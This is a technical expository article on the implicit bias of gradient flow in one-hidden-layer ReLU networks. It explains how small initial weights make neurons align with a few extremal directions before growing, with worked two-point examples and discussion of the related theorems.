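# Implicit bias of gradient flow in shallow ReLU networks toward sparse, neuron-aligned solutions

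## The network, its training equations and the many ways to fit the data

A shallow ReLU network is a neural network with one hidden layer. Each unit (neuron) in that layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Such a network often has far more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of its weights fit the examples exactly. The outputs of these settings can differ greatly on other inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches only some of these settings, even when the training objective has the same value at all of them. Researchers call this tendency the implicit bias of the method. When training starts from small random weights, the neurons' weight vectors gather along a few directions, and a network with hundreds of neurons can end up computing a function that two or three neurons could have computed.

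Interest in the subject began with a puzzle about how a network's width affects its test error. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no explicit penalty on the weights. On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as the network grew beyond that, even with five percent of the labels randomised, whereas the textbook account predicts that a bigger network will do worse on new images because it can memorise more. They guessed that the optimisation was keeping some measure of complexity low, perhaps the size of the weights.

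The size of the initial weights affects which curve a network fits through the data. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 with heights 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. From small initial weights, the trained network usually joined the points with straight segments. From larger ones, it fit the same points with a far more irregular curve. They then took one random draw of the initial weights and multiplied it by smaller and smaller constants. At a multiplier of 0.1 or less, the pieces of the learned function looked straight.

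### The network and its losses

Write the network as

h(x) = Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Here x is an input with d coordinates, m is the width, w_j is the vector of input weights of neuron j, and a_j is its output weight. The formula has no separate bias terms (constants added inside the ReLU), but if every input has an extra coordinate fixed at 1, the last entry of w_j serves as the bias. With a single real input, neuron j then computes a_j max(0, w_j x + b_j), where b_j is the bias. This function is flat on one side of the neuron's kink, the point −b_j/w_j, and sloped on the other.

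The training data are n pairs (x_i, y_i). For regression, the usual objective is the squared loss, (1/2n) Σ_i (h(x_i) − y_i)². For classification with labels +1 and −1, it is the logistic loss, (1/n) Σ_i ln(1 + exp(−y_i h(x_i))). Weights that give zero squared loss, so that h(x_i) = y_i for every i, are called an interpolating solution, or interpolator. The logistic loss never reaches zero. Once the network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its output lowers the loss further, so the weights can grow forever without reaching a minimum. The question is therefore where the weights end up in regression, and in which direction they diverge in classification.

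Interpolation imposes n equations on m(d + 1) unknowns, and some of the remaining freedom does not affect the function. Doubling w_j and halving a_j, or splitting a neuron into two parallel halves, leaves it the same everywhere. Other changes preserve the training outputs but alter the predictions at other inputs. With one real input, for example, three neurons whose kinks all lie between two neighbouring data points can add a spike of any height between those points while the network still fits the data perfectly.

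A neuron's fit to the data depends on which training inputs activate it. Its activation pattern is the list of inputs with w_j·x_i > 0, and all weight vectors with the same pattern form an activation cone, since multiplying w by a positive number changes no signs. The hyperplanes through the origin perpendicular to each x_i divide weight space into these cones. For example, four inputs in the plane, no two on a common line through the origin, give eight open cones separated by eight rays. The number of cones, counting boundaries, is at most on the order of min(3^n, n^d). *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) uses this bound to limit how many directions neurons can settle on. Inside one cone, the ReLU can be removed from the formula because the neuron adds a_j w_j·x_i on its active inputs and nothing on the others.

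### Gradient flow and the derivative at zero

Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps against the gradient of the loss L. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which all the weights θ together follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because a differential equation is easier to analyze than a long sequence of discrete steps.

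The ReLU has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and any value in between can be used there. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021). In exact arithmetic, the choice has no effect on stochastic gradient descent with probability one, because random weights moving in discrete steps essentially never make a neuron's input exactly 0. With rounding, the choice can matter. In 32-bit precision, two MNIST runs with the same starting weights and data order, one using derivative 0 and the other 1, were identical until iteration 65, when some neuron's input was computed as exactly 0 and the runs diverged. In 64-bit precision, they did not diverge.

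Gradient flow cannot avoid the kink even in exact arithmetic, because its path is continuous and a neuron that goes from on to off for input x_i must pass through w_j·x_i = 0. Suppose the inputs are orthogonal, and a neuron with negative output weight is on for an input whose output should be higher. The flow pushes w_j·x_i down until it hits zero. Below zero the ReLU is off and the push vanishes, so the value cannot become negative and must stay at zero. If the ReLU's derivative at 0 is set to 0, staying there satisfies the equation. With any other value, the equation gives a non-zero speed to a quantity that cannot move, so no solution continues past that moment. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022) use this argument in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* to prove that for orthogonal inputs the flow has a solution for all time if and only if the derivative at 0 is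 0.

That shows a solution exists, but not that it is unique. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) gives an example with two solutions from the same starting point, one that never moves and one that drives the loss to zero. They are the limits of flows with smoothed activations whose slopes at 0 are 0 and 1, respectively. Eberle, Jentzen and colleagues, in *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021), recover uniqueness within a restricted class of solutions. Boursier and colleagues avoid the problem by proving their theorems for every solution of the flow, which seems safer.

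### The neuron equations and balancedness

Take the squared loss and differentiate it with respect to the weights of one neuron. The same vector turns up in both derivatives:

D_j = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − h(x_i)) x_i, summed over the inputs with w_j·x_i > 0.

This is the sum of the active inputs, each weighted by its residual, the amount by which the output falls short of the label. In terms of D_j the flow reads

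dw_j/dt = a_j D_j and da_j/dt = w_j·D_j.

For the logistic loss, replace the residual by y_i / (1 + exp(y_i h(x_i))). Nothing else changes.

D_j depends on the neurons only through the network's output h and neuron j's activation pattern. Two neurons in the same cone therefore have the same D, even if their weights differ. While the output is still close to zero, the residuals are the labels (half the labels, for the logistic loss), D is a fixed vector in each cone, and the neurons evolve independently. A neuron that is off on every training input has D_j = 0 and never moves again.

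The equations also contain a conservation law. Multiply the equation for w_j by 2w_j and the equation for a_j by 2a_j. The results are

d‖w_j‖²/dt = 2 a_j w_j·D_j and d(a_j²)/dt = 2 a_j w_j·D_j,

so the difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖² stays constant throughout training. This is balancedness. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved it for every hidden neuron in networks of any depth, with incoming and outgoing weights in the two roles and any differentiable loss. What makes it work is homogeneity, the fact that scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive constant scales its output by the same constant. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) traces the drift that appears with other activations to their failure to commute with scaling. Real training takes finite steps, and there the law is only approximate: a gradient step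 of size η changes a_j² − ‖w_j‖² by η² [(w_j·D_j)² − a_j² ‖D_j‖²], which is second order in the step size.

Let α be the initialisation scale, the factor that multiplies the random starting weights. The difference a_j² − ‖w_j‖² is at most of order α² at the start and does not change during training. When α is small, a neuron that has grown to order-one size therefore has |a_j| ≈ ‖w_j‖, whatever the initial ratio between them. Many papers start with exact balance, |a_j| = ‖w_j‖ > 0. Then neither |a_j| nor ‖w_j‖ can reach zero in finite time, so the output weight keeps its sign s_j = ±1 and a_j = s_j ‖w_j‖. Since s_j is fixed, the vector w_j is enough to describe the neuron throughout training.

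### Turning is quick, growing is slow

Write the weight vector of a balanced neuron as w_j = r_j u_j, with length r_j and unit direction u_j. The neuron equations become

d(ln r_j)/dt = s_j u_j·D_j and du_j/dt = s_j (D_j − (u_j·D_j) u_j).

The component of D_j along the neuron changes its length, and the perpendicular component turns it. The direction and the logarithm of the length both change at a rate of at most ‖D_j‖, but the length has further to go when α is small. The direction only needs to turn through an angle of order 1, and r_j does not appear in its equation, so a tiny neuron turns as readily as a large one. The length has to grow by a factor of order 1/α before the neuron affects the output, which takes a time of order log(1/α) under exponential growth.

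Let D be a fixed vector of length 1, and let a neuron with positive output weight start perpendicular to D with length 10^−6. After time t, the cosine of its angle to D is tanh(t), and its length has grown by a factor of cosh(t). At t = 3 the neuron is within six degrees of D but only about ten times its initial length, so its contribution to the output, which scales like r², is still about 10^−10. It reaches length 1 at around t = 14.5. Shrinking the initial length to 10^−12 would delay this by about another 14 units of time without changing how long the neuron takes to turn toward D.

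In a real network, D_j changes whenever the neuron crosses into another cone, and the output is never exactly zero, so a proof has to control both effects. For inputs in general position, Boursier and Flammarion show that up to time ε log(1/α)/D_max, where D_max is the largest ‖D‖ at zero output and ε is any constant below one third, every output weight stays within a factor α^(−2ε) of its starting size. Since that size is proportional to α, the whole network stays small. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) gives a bound of the same logarithmic form for a class of classification problems. The order of events also holds under some departures from the theory's assumptions. In *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026), a network of 1,000 neurons was trained by stochastic gradient descent, one example at a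 time. Its neurons first changed direction while the loss hardly changed, then grew as the loss fell once their alignment had improved.

Large initial weights lead instead to the lazy regime, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach define in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) as training in which the model behaves like its linearisation around the starting weights. In the equations above, the output responds to the residuals at a speed proportional to the total squared length of the neurons. When that total is large, the residuals vanish, and every D_j with them, before any neuron has had time to turn. Activation patterns barely change, so the network acts like a fixed kernel method, a linear fit on features set by the random starting weights. Many neurons of moderate size also make the total large. Theorists who want the neurons to turn therefore usually start each one at size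 α/√m, which keeps the total squared length at order α² for any m.

### Small weights and the variation norm

If training keeps the weights small, as Neyshabur and colleagues guessed, it matters what small weights mean for the function. The sum of squared weights looks like a poor measure at first, since one can change it without touching the function. Replace (a_j, w_j) by (a_j/c, c w_j) for some c > 0, and the neuron computes exactly what it did before. Half of its squared weights becomes

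½ (a_j²/c² + c² ‖w_j‖²) ≥ |a_j| ‖w_j‖,

by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, with equality when c² = |a_j|/‖w_j‖, which is to say when the neuron is balanced. A neuron with a = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1 costs 8.5. Rescaled to a = 2 and ‖w‖ = 2 it costs 4, the product of the two sizes, and no further rescaling can improve on that. After the best rescaling of every neuron, half the squared weights equals Σ_j |a_j| ‖w_j‖, the sum of the neurons' strengths.

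The variation norm of a function is the smallest total strength needed to represent it as a ReLU network of any width, including infinite width. Formally, it is the smallest total mass of a signed measure μ on the unit sphere of directions such that f(x) = ∫ max(0, u·x) dμ(u). *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) studied learning in this form. Finitely many neurons are enough in practice, because the smallest variation equals the smallest total strength over finite representations, as *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) states explicitly. Minimising half the squared weights over all interpolators is therefore the same problem as minimising the variation norm over all functions that fit the data, provided the network is wide enough. Neyshabur and colleagues show that more than n neurons suffice.

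Expressing the problem in terms of the measure μ, rather than the weights, makes it convex. But finding the best neuron to add next is still a hard non-convex search, and Bach could not find relaxations strong enough to give an algorithm with provably polynomial running time.

The variation norm also explains why small weights and few directions might occur together. If two neurons have the same activation pattern and output weights of the same sign, a single neuron with the combined vector |a_1| w_1 + |a_2| w_2 can produce their total output on the training data. By the triangle inequality, its strength is at most the sum of theirs, and strictly less unless the two were already parallel. So a minimum-norm interpolator, meaning one with the smallest sum of squared weights, has at most one direction for each activation cone and each sign. Gradient flow does not automatically produce this property.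 Balancedness ensures that rescaling a single neuron cannot reduce the sum of squared weights, but merging neurons still might.

### Three things "sparse" can mean

Authors in this area describe trained networks as sparse, and they do not all mean the same thing.

"Sparse" can mean that the neurons contributing to the output point in few distinct directions. The number of these directions is the network's effective width. The survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026) uses "sparse" in this sense and illustrates it with a network whose neurons point in only three directions after 3,000 iterations. Theory predicts few directions because neurons in the early phase can stop turning only at special directions called extremal vectors, and there are usually few of these.

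Having few non-zero neurons is a stronger property than having few directions. A thousand non-zero neurons can all point in one direction, and a single neuron could replace them without changing the function, but training does not usually make this replacement. In the experiments of *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, many neurons contribute unequally to a shared direction, and the starting weights predict each neuron's contribution. The variation norm does not distinguish these cases either, since splitting a neuron into parallel copies leaves the total strength unchanged. Some minimum-norm interpolator is guaranteed to use at most n + 1 neurons, but others may use all m.

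The last meaning, few linear pieces, describes the learned function rather than the weights. With one real input, neurons that share a direction share a kink, so k directions produce at most k kinks. But a function with few kinks doesn't always come from a network with few directions. For example, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) uses two directions but equals z, which has no kink. With more inputs, k directions can divide the input space into many more than k pieces.

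Whether a small norm gives a function with few pieces depends on whether the norm includes the biases. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, left them out. For one real input, the penalty on a function f is then the total change in its slope, ∫|f''(x)| dx, or |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| if that is larger. Joining the data points with straight lines minimises this penalty, but so do other functions, because a gradual change in slope adds no more to it than the same change at a single kink. Networks with 20 and 100 neurons, fitted to the same ten points with a very small penalty on the weights, reached the same minimum with visibly different functions. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, included the biases in the norm. The change in slope at x is then weighted by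 √(1 + x²), which makes the minimum-norm interpolator unique and sparse in its number of kinks. Treating the bias as one more input coordinate includes it in ‖w_j‖, so the weighted penalty applies to the network defined above when it has a single real input.

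## How neurons turn toward a few directions before they grow

As long as all the weights are tiny, the vector D in a neuron's equations depends only on the data and on the neuron's activation pattern. Write D(w, 0) for its value at weights w when the network's output is exactly zero. For the squared loss it is

D(w, 0) = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, summed over the inputs with w·x_i > 0,

and for the logistic loss it is half of that.

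Maennel and colleagues based the original account of early alignment on this vector. In their runs with one real input, the kinks of the neurons slid along the axis and gathered at a few positions while the training loss stayed roughly constant, and the loss fell only afterward. In their explanation, the data define a landscape with few peaks and valleys over all possible directions, and each neuron moves uphill or downhill on it independently of the others.

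### The landscape G

The height of the landscape at w is

G(w) = w·D(w, 0) = (1/n) Σ_i y_i max(0, w·x_i).

G is large when a single neuron with weights w gives large outputs on the inputs with large positive labels. Inside an activation cone, the set of active inputs is fixed, so G is linear with gradient D(w, 0). At the boundary between two cones, one term enters or leaves the sum, but that term is zero on the boundary, so G is continuous there with a kink.

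The unit direction u of a balanced neuron follows the turning equation du/dt = s (D − (u·D) u), where s = ±1 is the sign of the neuron's output weight and D is short for D(w, 0). The term in parentheses is the gradient of G along the unit sphere, so the neuron moves uphill on G if its output weight is positive and downhill if it is negative. sG(u) rises at rate ‖D‖² sin²θ, where θ is the angle between u and D, so the motion stops only where D is zero or u is parallel to D.

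While the neuron stays in one cone, D is constant and the equation has an exact solution. If c is the cosine of the angle between u and sD, then dc/dt = ‖D‖ (1 − c²), which gives

c(t) = tanh(‖D‖ t + artanh c(0)).

So the neuron turns toward D if its output weight is positive and toward −D if it is negative, and the gap 1 − c eventually shrinks like e^(−2‖D‖t). If this target direction lies in the neuron's current cone, the neuron settles on it. Otherwise, the neuron reaches a cone boundary on the way, where its activation pattern changes and D changes with it. A cone cannot contain both D and −D, because their dot products with each input have opposite signs, so each cone contains at most one direction where a neuron can settle.

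These resting directions give the extremal vectors. Boursier and Flammarion call D(w, 0) extremal if it is non-zero and either it or its negative lies in the cone of w. Their cones include the lower-dimensional ones, where w·x_i = 0 for some inputs, so a neuron can also come to rest on a boundary.

### What happens at a boundary

A neuron at the boundary w·x_k = 0 moves across it at speed s D·x_k, where a positive speed means that x_k is about to switch on. On the side where x_k is already on, D contains the extra term y_k x_k / n, so the speed there is higher by s y_k ‖x_k‖² / n.

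Often the speed has the same sign on both sides, and the neuron crosses. One entry of its activation pattern flips, and the neuron starts turning toward a new target.

If the neuron's output weight has the same sign as the label y_k, the extra term is positive, and the two velocities can point away from each other. When they do, neurons on the active side of the boundary stay active on x_k, while neurons on the other side move away from the boundary.

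If the signs differ, both speeds can point toward the boundary w·x_k = 0, and the neuron then stays on it. Gradient descent with finite steps would zigzag across the boundary, but in the flow the neuron slides along it, driven by the part of D parallel to the boundary. Maennel and colleagues point out that this part is the same on both sides, so the sliding motion is well defined.

A neuron can also lose its last active input and switch off permanently. Some neurons start out switched off, and early alignment switches off others.

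Since sG(u) never decreases, a neuron cannot keep moving from cone to cone forever. Maennel and colleagues bound the time a neuron takes to come within an angle δ of a vector ±D by a constant divided by sin²δ, times the number of cones it might enter. This proves that the turning ends, but the number of cones can be so large that the bound is of little use for estimating how long the turning takes.

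### Two points in the plane

Two training points are enough to show most of this. Let both labels be 1, so that D is half the sum of the active inputs, and let x₁ = (1, 0). The second input x₂ is either (0.6, 0.8), at an angle of 53° to x₁, or (−0.6, 0.8), at an angle of 127°.

| Active inputs | D when x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | Is D in its own cone? | D when x₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) | Is D in its own cone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
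| both | (0.8, 0.4) | yes | (0.2, 0.4) | yes |
| x₁ only | (0.5, 0) | no | (0.5, 0) | yes |
| x₂ only | (0.3, 0.4) | no | (−0.3, 0.4) | yes |
| neither | (0, 0) | – | (0, 0) | – |

With the inputs 53° apart, there is one extremal vector, (0.8, 0.4). A neuron with positive output weight that is on for x₁ only starts turning toward (0.5, 0). Because that vector has a positive product with x₂, the neuron switches on for x₂ before it gets there, and then turns toward (0.8, 0.4). A positive neuron that starts on for x₂ only likewise switches on for x₁ and then turns toward (0.8, 0.4). If the starting directions are uniformly random, 65% of the positive neurons end up at (0.8, 0.4), and the other 35% are off for both inputs from the start. Neurons with negative output weight turn away from (0.8, 0.4), switch off for one input and then the other, and stay off.

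With the inputs 127° apart, G has three peaks, at the directions of (0.5, 0), (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.4). Positive neurons on either side of a boundary between peaks turn away from it, so each stays in the cone where it began. About 35% settle on x₁, 35% on x₂ and 15% on the direction between them, and the other 15% are inactive from the start.

These three are the extremal vectors for neurons with positive output weight. The definition also includes the two valleys between the peaks, which give the extremal vectors (0.32, 0.24) and (0, 0.4). Both lie on cone boundaries, since (0.32, 0.24) is perpendicular to x₂ and (0, 0.4) is perpendicular to x₁. About 35% of the neurons with negative output weight start between two peaks and get stuck in the valley there, and the rest end up switched off. A neuron's length changes at the relative rate sG(u), which is −0.4 for the stuck neurons, so they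 shrink and do not matter for the output.

Once a positive neuron has aligned, it grows at the relative rate ‖D‖. In the second dataset, this rate is 0.5 for the neurons on x₁ and x₂ and about 0.447 for the middle group between them. Maennel and colleagues argue that groups of neurons become important in order of decreasing ‖D‖, and that the groups separate completely as α goes to zero. But the separation can improve very slowly as α shrinks. By the time a neuron on x₁ has grown from length α to length 1, a neuron in the middle group has reached about α^0.106, which is 0.23 for α = 10^−6 and still 0.05 for α = 10^−12. So a network with realistic small weights can retain directions that vanish in the limit.

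### The theorem behind the heuristic

Maennel and colleagues concluded that, for almost every choice of starting weights, the trained function converges to one of finitely many functions as α goes to zero. Each of these functions results from training a small network that starts with one neuron of infinitesimal length for each vector in a chosen set of extremal vectors. The possible functions depend on the data but not on the width of the original network. Maennel and colleagues called the last part of their argument a "physicist's proof". It relies on the flow having a unique solution in almost all cases, which they asserted without a formal proof, and it doesn't establish how small α must be for the result to be accurate.

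They also noticed that the limit can leave too few neurons. Suppose the inputs lie inside the unit ball, apart from the constant coordinate for the bias, and all labels are positive. Then every pair of inputs has a positive inner product, as in the 53° example, and the only cone with an extremal vector is the one where neurons are active on every input. The surviving neurons act as a single neuron, which is generally not enough to fit the labels. Boursier and Flammarion later proved that this failure occurs for a dataset of three points.

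Their alignment theorem replaces the heuristic with a statement about a positive α and a finite time. It covers the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, and both the squared and the logistic loss. The assumptions are these:

- The data come from a continuous distribution, which rules out coincidences such as an extremal vector lying exactly on the edge of its cone.
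- Each neuron starts at size α/√m, with |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖.
- G has no saddle point on the sphere.
- α is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width.

All the neurons stay small until time τ = ε log(1/α)/D_max, with ε below one third, and the network's output up to then is at most of order α^(2−4ε). At time τ, each neuron the theorem covers is either off on every input or aligned with an extremal vector D. For an aligned neuron that is growing, the inner product of w_j/a_j with D is within order α^(ε‖D‖/D_max) of its maximum, ‖D‖. Neurons with a smaller ‖D‖ turn more slowly, so the exponent is smaller for them. Neurons with positive output weight end at local maxima of G, and neurons with negative output weight end at local minima.

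With α = 10^−6 and ε = 0.3, τ is about 4.1/D_max, the output is of order 10^−5, and the shortfall for the fastest neurons is of order 0.016, up to constants that depend on the data. For a balanced neuron, a relative shortfall of that size corresponds to an angle of about 10°, because the cosine is flat near zero. The theorem therefore describes neurons that have gathered near a direction rather than exactly on it.

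The proof follows the heuristic and bounds its errors. Within a time that does not depend on α, each covered neuron either switches off or comes close to its resting direction. The output is not exactly zero, so D differs slightly from D(w, 0), but extremal vectors lie strictly inside their cones and a small enough error cannot push them out. After this initial time, the neuron's activation pattern stays the same until τ, and the tanh equation gives exponential convergence.

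### Neurons and data the theorem leaves out

Some neurons start at a small angle δ from the exact opposite of their target direction. If the cone is wide enough, the tanh solution implies that such a neuron needs a time of about ln(2/δ)/‖D‖ just to become perpendicular to its target. This time is finite with probability one for any fixed network. But the theorem requires a cutoff for δ chosen in advance, and in a very wide network a small fraction of neurons will always have δ below it. These neurons may still be turning when the others start to grow.

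The condition |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ excludes neurons whose output weight is small relative to their input weights. Without balance, the turning rate is multiplied by |a_j|/‖w_j‖, so these neurons turn slowly. In an experiment with 40 points on a line, Boursier and Flammarion drew the input and output weights independently. When some neurons began to grow noticeably, at around iteration 6,500, the neurons as a whole still pointed in all directions. The researchers attribute this to the neurons with |a_j| < ‖w_j‖. Since standard initialisations do not enforce the condition, alignment in practice may be less complete than the theorem suggests.

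The theorem also requires any neuron whose weights reach zero to stay at zero. Balanced neurons meet this requirement because they never reach zero, and the usual convention that the ReLU has derivative 0 at 0 also ensures it.

The saddle assumption is harder to judge. A neuron can spend arbitrarily long near a saddle of G, and the flow may have several solutions there. G has no saddles when the inputs have two coordinates, or in the datasets for which anyone had described the whole of training at the time. For other data, Boursier and Flammarion prove a version of the result that allows saddles but puts a stronger condition on the neurons. They do not know in general how the threshold for α changes with the number of samples or the dimension.

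### Two other proofs from 2024

*Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) makes no assumption about saddles of G and covers a larger class of networks. It requires only that multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c². Shallow ReLU networks satisfy this, as do deep ReLU networks with exactly two trainable layers.

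The proof starts by dividing the weights by α. As α goes to zero, the rescaled weights follow gradient ascent on the correlation between the labels and the network's output, which plays the role of G. The proof then shows that this ascent always either converges in direction or shrinks to zero. One can therefore fix a time long enough for the direction to settle, then choose α small enough for the approximation to hold until that time. For a network that is a sum of neurons, the result applies to each neuron separately.

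Because α is chosen last, the theorem gives no formula for it. The proof also needs the ascent to have only one solution from the given starting weights. Kumar and Haupt give the example of the function u₁|u₂|, where this fails. Starting from (1, 0), one solution stays on the axis forever, while others stay for an arbitrarily long time and then leave, so no waiting time is long enough for all of them. Almost every other starting point in this example has only one solution, but Kumar and Haupt could not prove the same for ReLU networks in general and left the question open.

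They also prove that small neurons align near some later saddle points of the loss, where one group of neurons has grown and the rest are still near zero. The small neurons there align according to the remaining residuals instead of the labels. Early alignment is therefore a special case of a process that can happen again during training.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, follow the neurons for longer and track how fast they grow. They use the logistic loss, balanced starting weights and a very slightly smoothed ReLU, and for technical reasons they require an odd number of input coordinates. They find that only the neurons at the global extrema of |G| become prominent. Other neurons may also have aligned, but when the prominent ones reach a small size r, the others are smaller by a further power of r.

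The 127° example has an even number of coordinates, so the theorem does not apply, but the growth rates computed above lead to the same conclusion. The directions x₁ and x₂ tie for the highest value of G, and neurons along the direction between them fall behind, though very slowly. Tsoy and Konstantinov also show that the prominent neurons approximately keep their directions until they reach a small constant size, provided that no training input is nearly perpendicular to any of those directions. Until then, the whole network behaves like one with a single neuron for each global extremum.

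They apply this to data in an exclusive-or pattern, with positive labels clustered around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and negative labels around (0, 1) and (0, −1). The data points also have further coordinates. If the clusters are tight, |G| has exactly four global extrema, at the cluster centres. A random neuron goes to each with probability about one quarter, so a network of m neurons misses at least one with probability about 4(3/4)^m, or 1% for 20 neurons. In an experiment with 4,096 ordinary ReLU neurons in the plane, almost all ended in the four predicted directions, and the few that did not had smaller weights.

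Neither paper gives a threshold for α that holds at every width, so neither covers the limit of infinitely many neurons at a fixed α. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem has such a threshold and covers this limit, so they could use it to show that even an infinitely wide network can fail to fit its data. For a network of moderate width, Tsoy and Konstantinov's result is more informative about the learned function, because it distinguishes the directions that will matter from those that only attract some tiny neurons.

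### How few directions?

*An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025) notes that if there are more neurons than stable directions, many neurons must share a direction. How much this sharing simplifies the network depends on the number of stable directions. The bound on the number of cones, of order min(3^n, n^d), also limits the number of extremal vectors, but for a realistic dataset it allows far more directions than the network has neurons.

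The actual number of extremal vectors can be much lower. Both two-point datasets above have eight cones, counting the four boundary rays, but one has a single extremal vector and the other has five. The labels also affect the extremal vectors. If x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) has label −1 instead of 1, there are two, (0.32, −0.24) and (0, −0.4), and both lie on boundaries. The positive neurons gather at the first, where they are active for x₁ and exactly at the ReLU's kink for x₂.

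According to Boursier and Flammarion, the datasets in studies that describe the whole course of training have one or two extremal vectors, except for one exclusive-or dataset with four. They later found two for a linear data model with many samples. These low counts are encouraging but not representative, because researchers chose most of the datasets for being simple enough to analyze. No general count is known, but Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that the number does not grow with n for typical structured data in low dimension.

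Maennel and colleagues also found some experimental evidence for this. When they drew training points from a W-shaped function with five linear pieces, the network's kinks gathered at the function's bends rather than at every data point. They also simulated the idealised process on MNIST by training a few neurons at a time and always adding the one that lowered the loss most after a short trial. This needed far fewer neurons than there were training images. Its test accuracy was close to that of ordinary gradient descent when there were many training images but clearly worse when there were few, so the idealised process leaves out something that helps ordinary training.

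### Earlier experiments with smooth activations

For smooth activations, the number of directions depends much more on the activation. In *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training* (2022), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with 5 inputs and 50 hidden neurons on 80 points from a sum of sine functions. They used starting weights with standard deviation 0.005 and trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. After 100 passes through the data, they compared the directions of all pairs of neurons. With the activation tanh(x), the neurons lay along a single line, pointing one way or the other. With x tanh(x) they lay along two lines, and with x² tanh(x) along three.

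Larger networks showed similar patterns. In a network with five hidden layers, each with a different activation, the neurons in successive layers condensed onto three, two, one, one and one lines, as predicted from the activations. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, with two fully connected layers at the end, the 1,024 neurons of the first fully connected layer condensed onto one line with tanh and two with x tanh(x). The convolutional part used ReLUs, but the layers in which condensation was measured did not.

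From these runs they conjectured that the number of directions early in training is at most twice the activation's multiplicity, the order of its first non-zero derivative at zero. They analyzed this theoretically for multiplicity one, and for any multiplicity when the layer has one-dimensional input. Tanh, for example, has multiplicity one. When the weights are tiny, tanh(w·x) is almost equal to w·x, so each neuron responds to every input with nearly the same slope. All neurons then have the same D, the sum of all the inputs weighted by their residuals, and can only turn toward D or −D.

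A ReLU neuron stays nonlinear however small its weights are, because scaling w down does not change which inputs activate it. Different neurons therefore still respond to different sets of inputs and have different vectors D. This means the multiplicity rule does not apply to ReLU networks, and one has to find the maxima and minima of G for each dataset.

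## Orthogonal inputs: fitting the data one neuron at a time

If the training inputs are mutually orthogonal, one can track every neuron throughout training. The theory is more complete for this case than for any other regression problem with shallow ReLU networks. Early alignment explains only part of the outcome. The tiny neurons can align with almost as many different directions as there are neurons, but the trained network uses few of these directions because only a few neurons ever grow.

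Assume for simplicity that every input has length 1, so that x_i·x_k is 1 for i = k and 0 otherwise. Orthogonality is a strong assumption because at most d inputs can satisfy it, and at most two can if the data have one real input and a constant coordinate for the bias. Random inputs in high dimension are nearly orthogonal, but Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, whose 2022 paper began the study of this case, expect their proof to extend only to inner products of order α. Two random unit vectors in dimension d have an inner product of around 1/√d, so for α = 10^−6 the dimension would have to be about 10^12.

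### Why a neuron that switches off stays off

Take the neuron equation dw_j/dt = a_j D_j and multiply both sides by one input x_i. The vector D_j is a weighted sum of the active inputs, and orthogonality removes every term except the one for x_i itself:

d(w_j·x_i)/dt = a_j (y_i − h(x_i))/n if w_j·x_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Because the inputs are orthogonal, the other inputs have no effect on w_j·x_i, so once the neuron is inactive on x_i, it stays inactive on x_i. If the inputs were correlated, the other active inputs could raise w_j·x_i above zero again. With a leaky ReLU, x_i still contributes to the neuron's gradient when the neuron is inactive on it, so the neuron can become active again.

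Early in training the residuals are just the labels, so w_j·x_i grows if a_j and y_i have the same sign and otherwise falls to zero. After early alignment, neuron j is therefore active only on the set

S_j = the inputs on which it started active and whose label has the sign of a_j.

The neuron's components in all other directions are zero or stay at their initial size. As its components along the inputs in S_j grow, the neuron turns toward D_j = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i, summed over S_j, or toward −D_j if its output weight is negative. It settles on this extremal vector.

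Two neurons settle on the same direction only if they have the same set. A random starting vector is active on each input with probability one half, and these events are independent because the inputs are orthogonal. With 32 positive and 32 negative labels, a thousand neurons will almost certainly all have different sets, so early alignment leaves each pointing in a different direction.

### How one neuron fits its points

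Let Y_j be the square root of the sum of y_i² over S_j, so that D_j has length Y_j/n. Once neuron j lies along D_j (or −D_j) and has squared length q, its output on each input in S_j is q y_i/Y_j. These outputs are proportional to the labels, so the neuron reaches all of its labels at the same moment, when q = Y_j. If no other neuron interferes, q follows the logistic equation

dq/dt = 2 (Y_j/n) (1 − q/Y_j) q.

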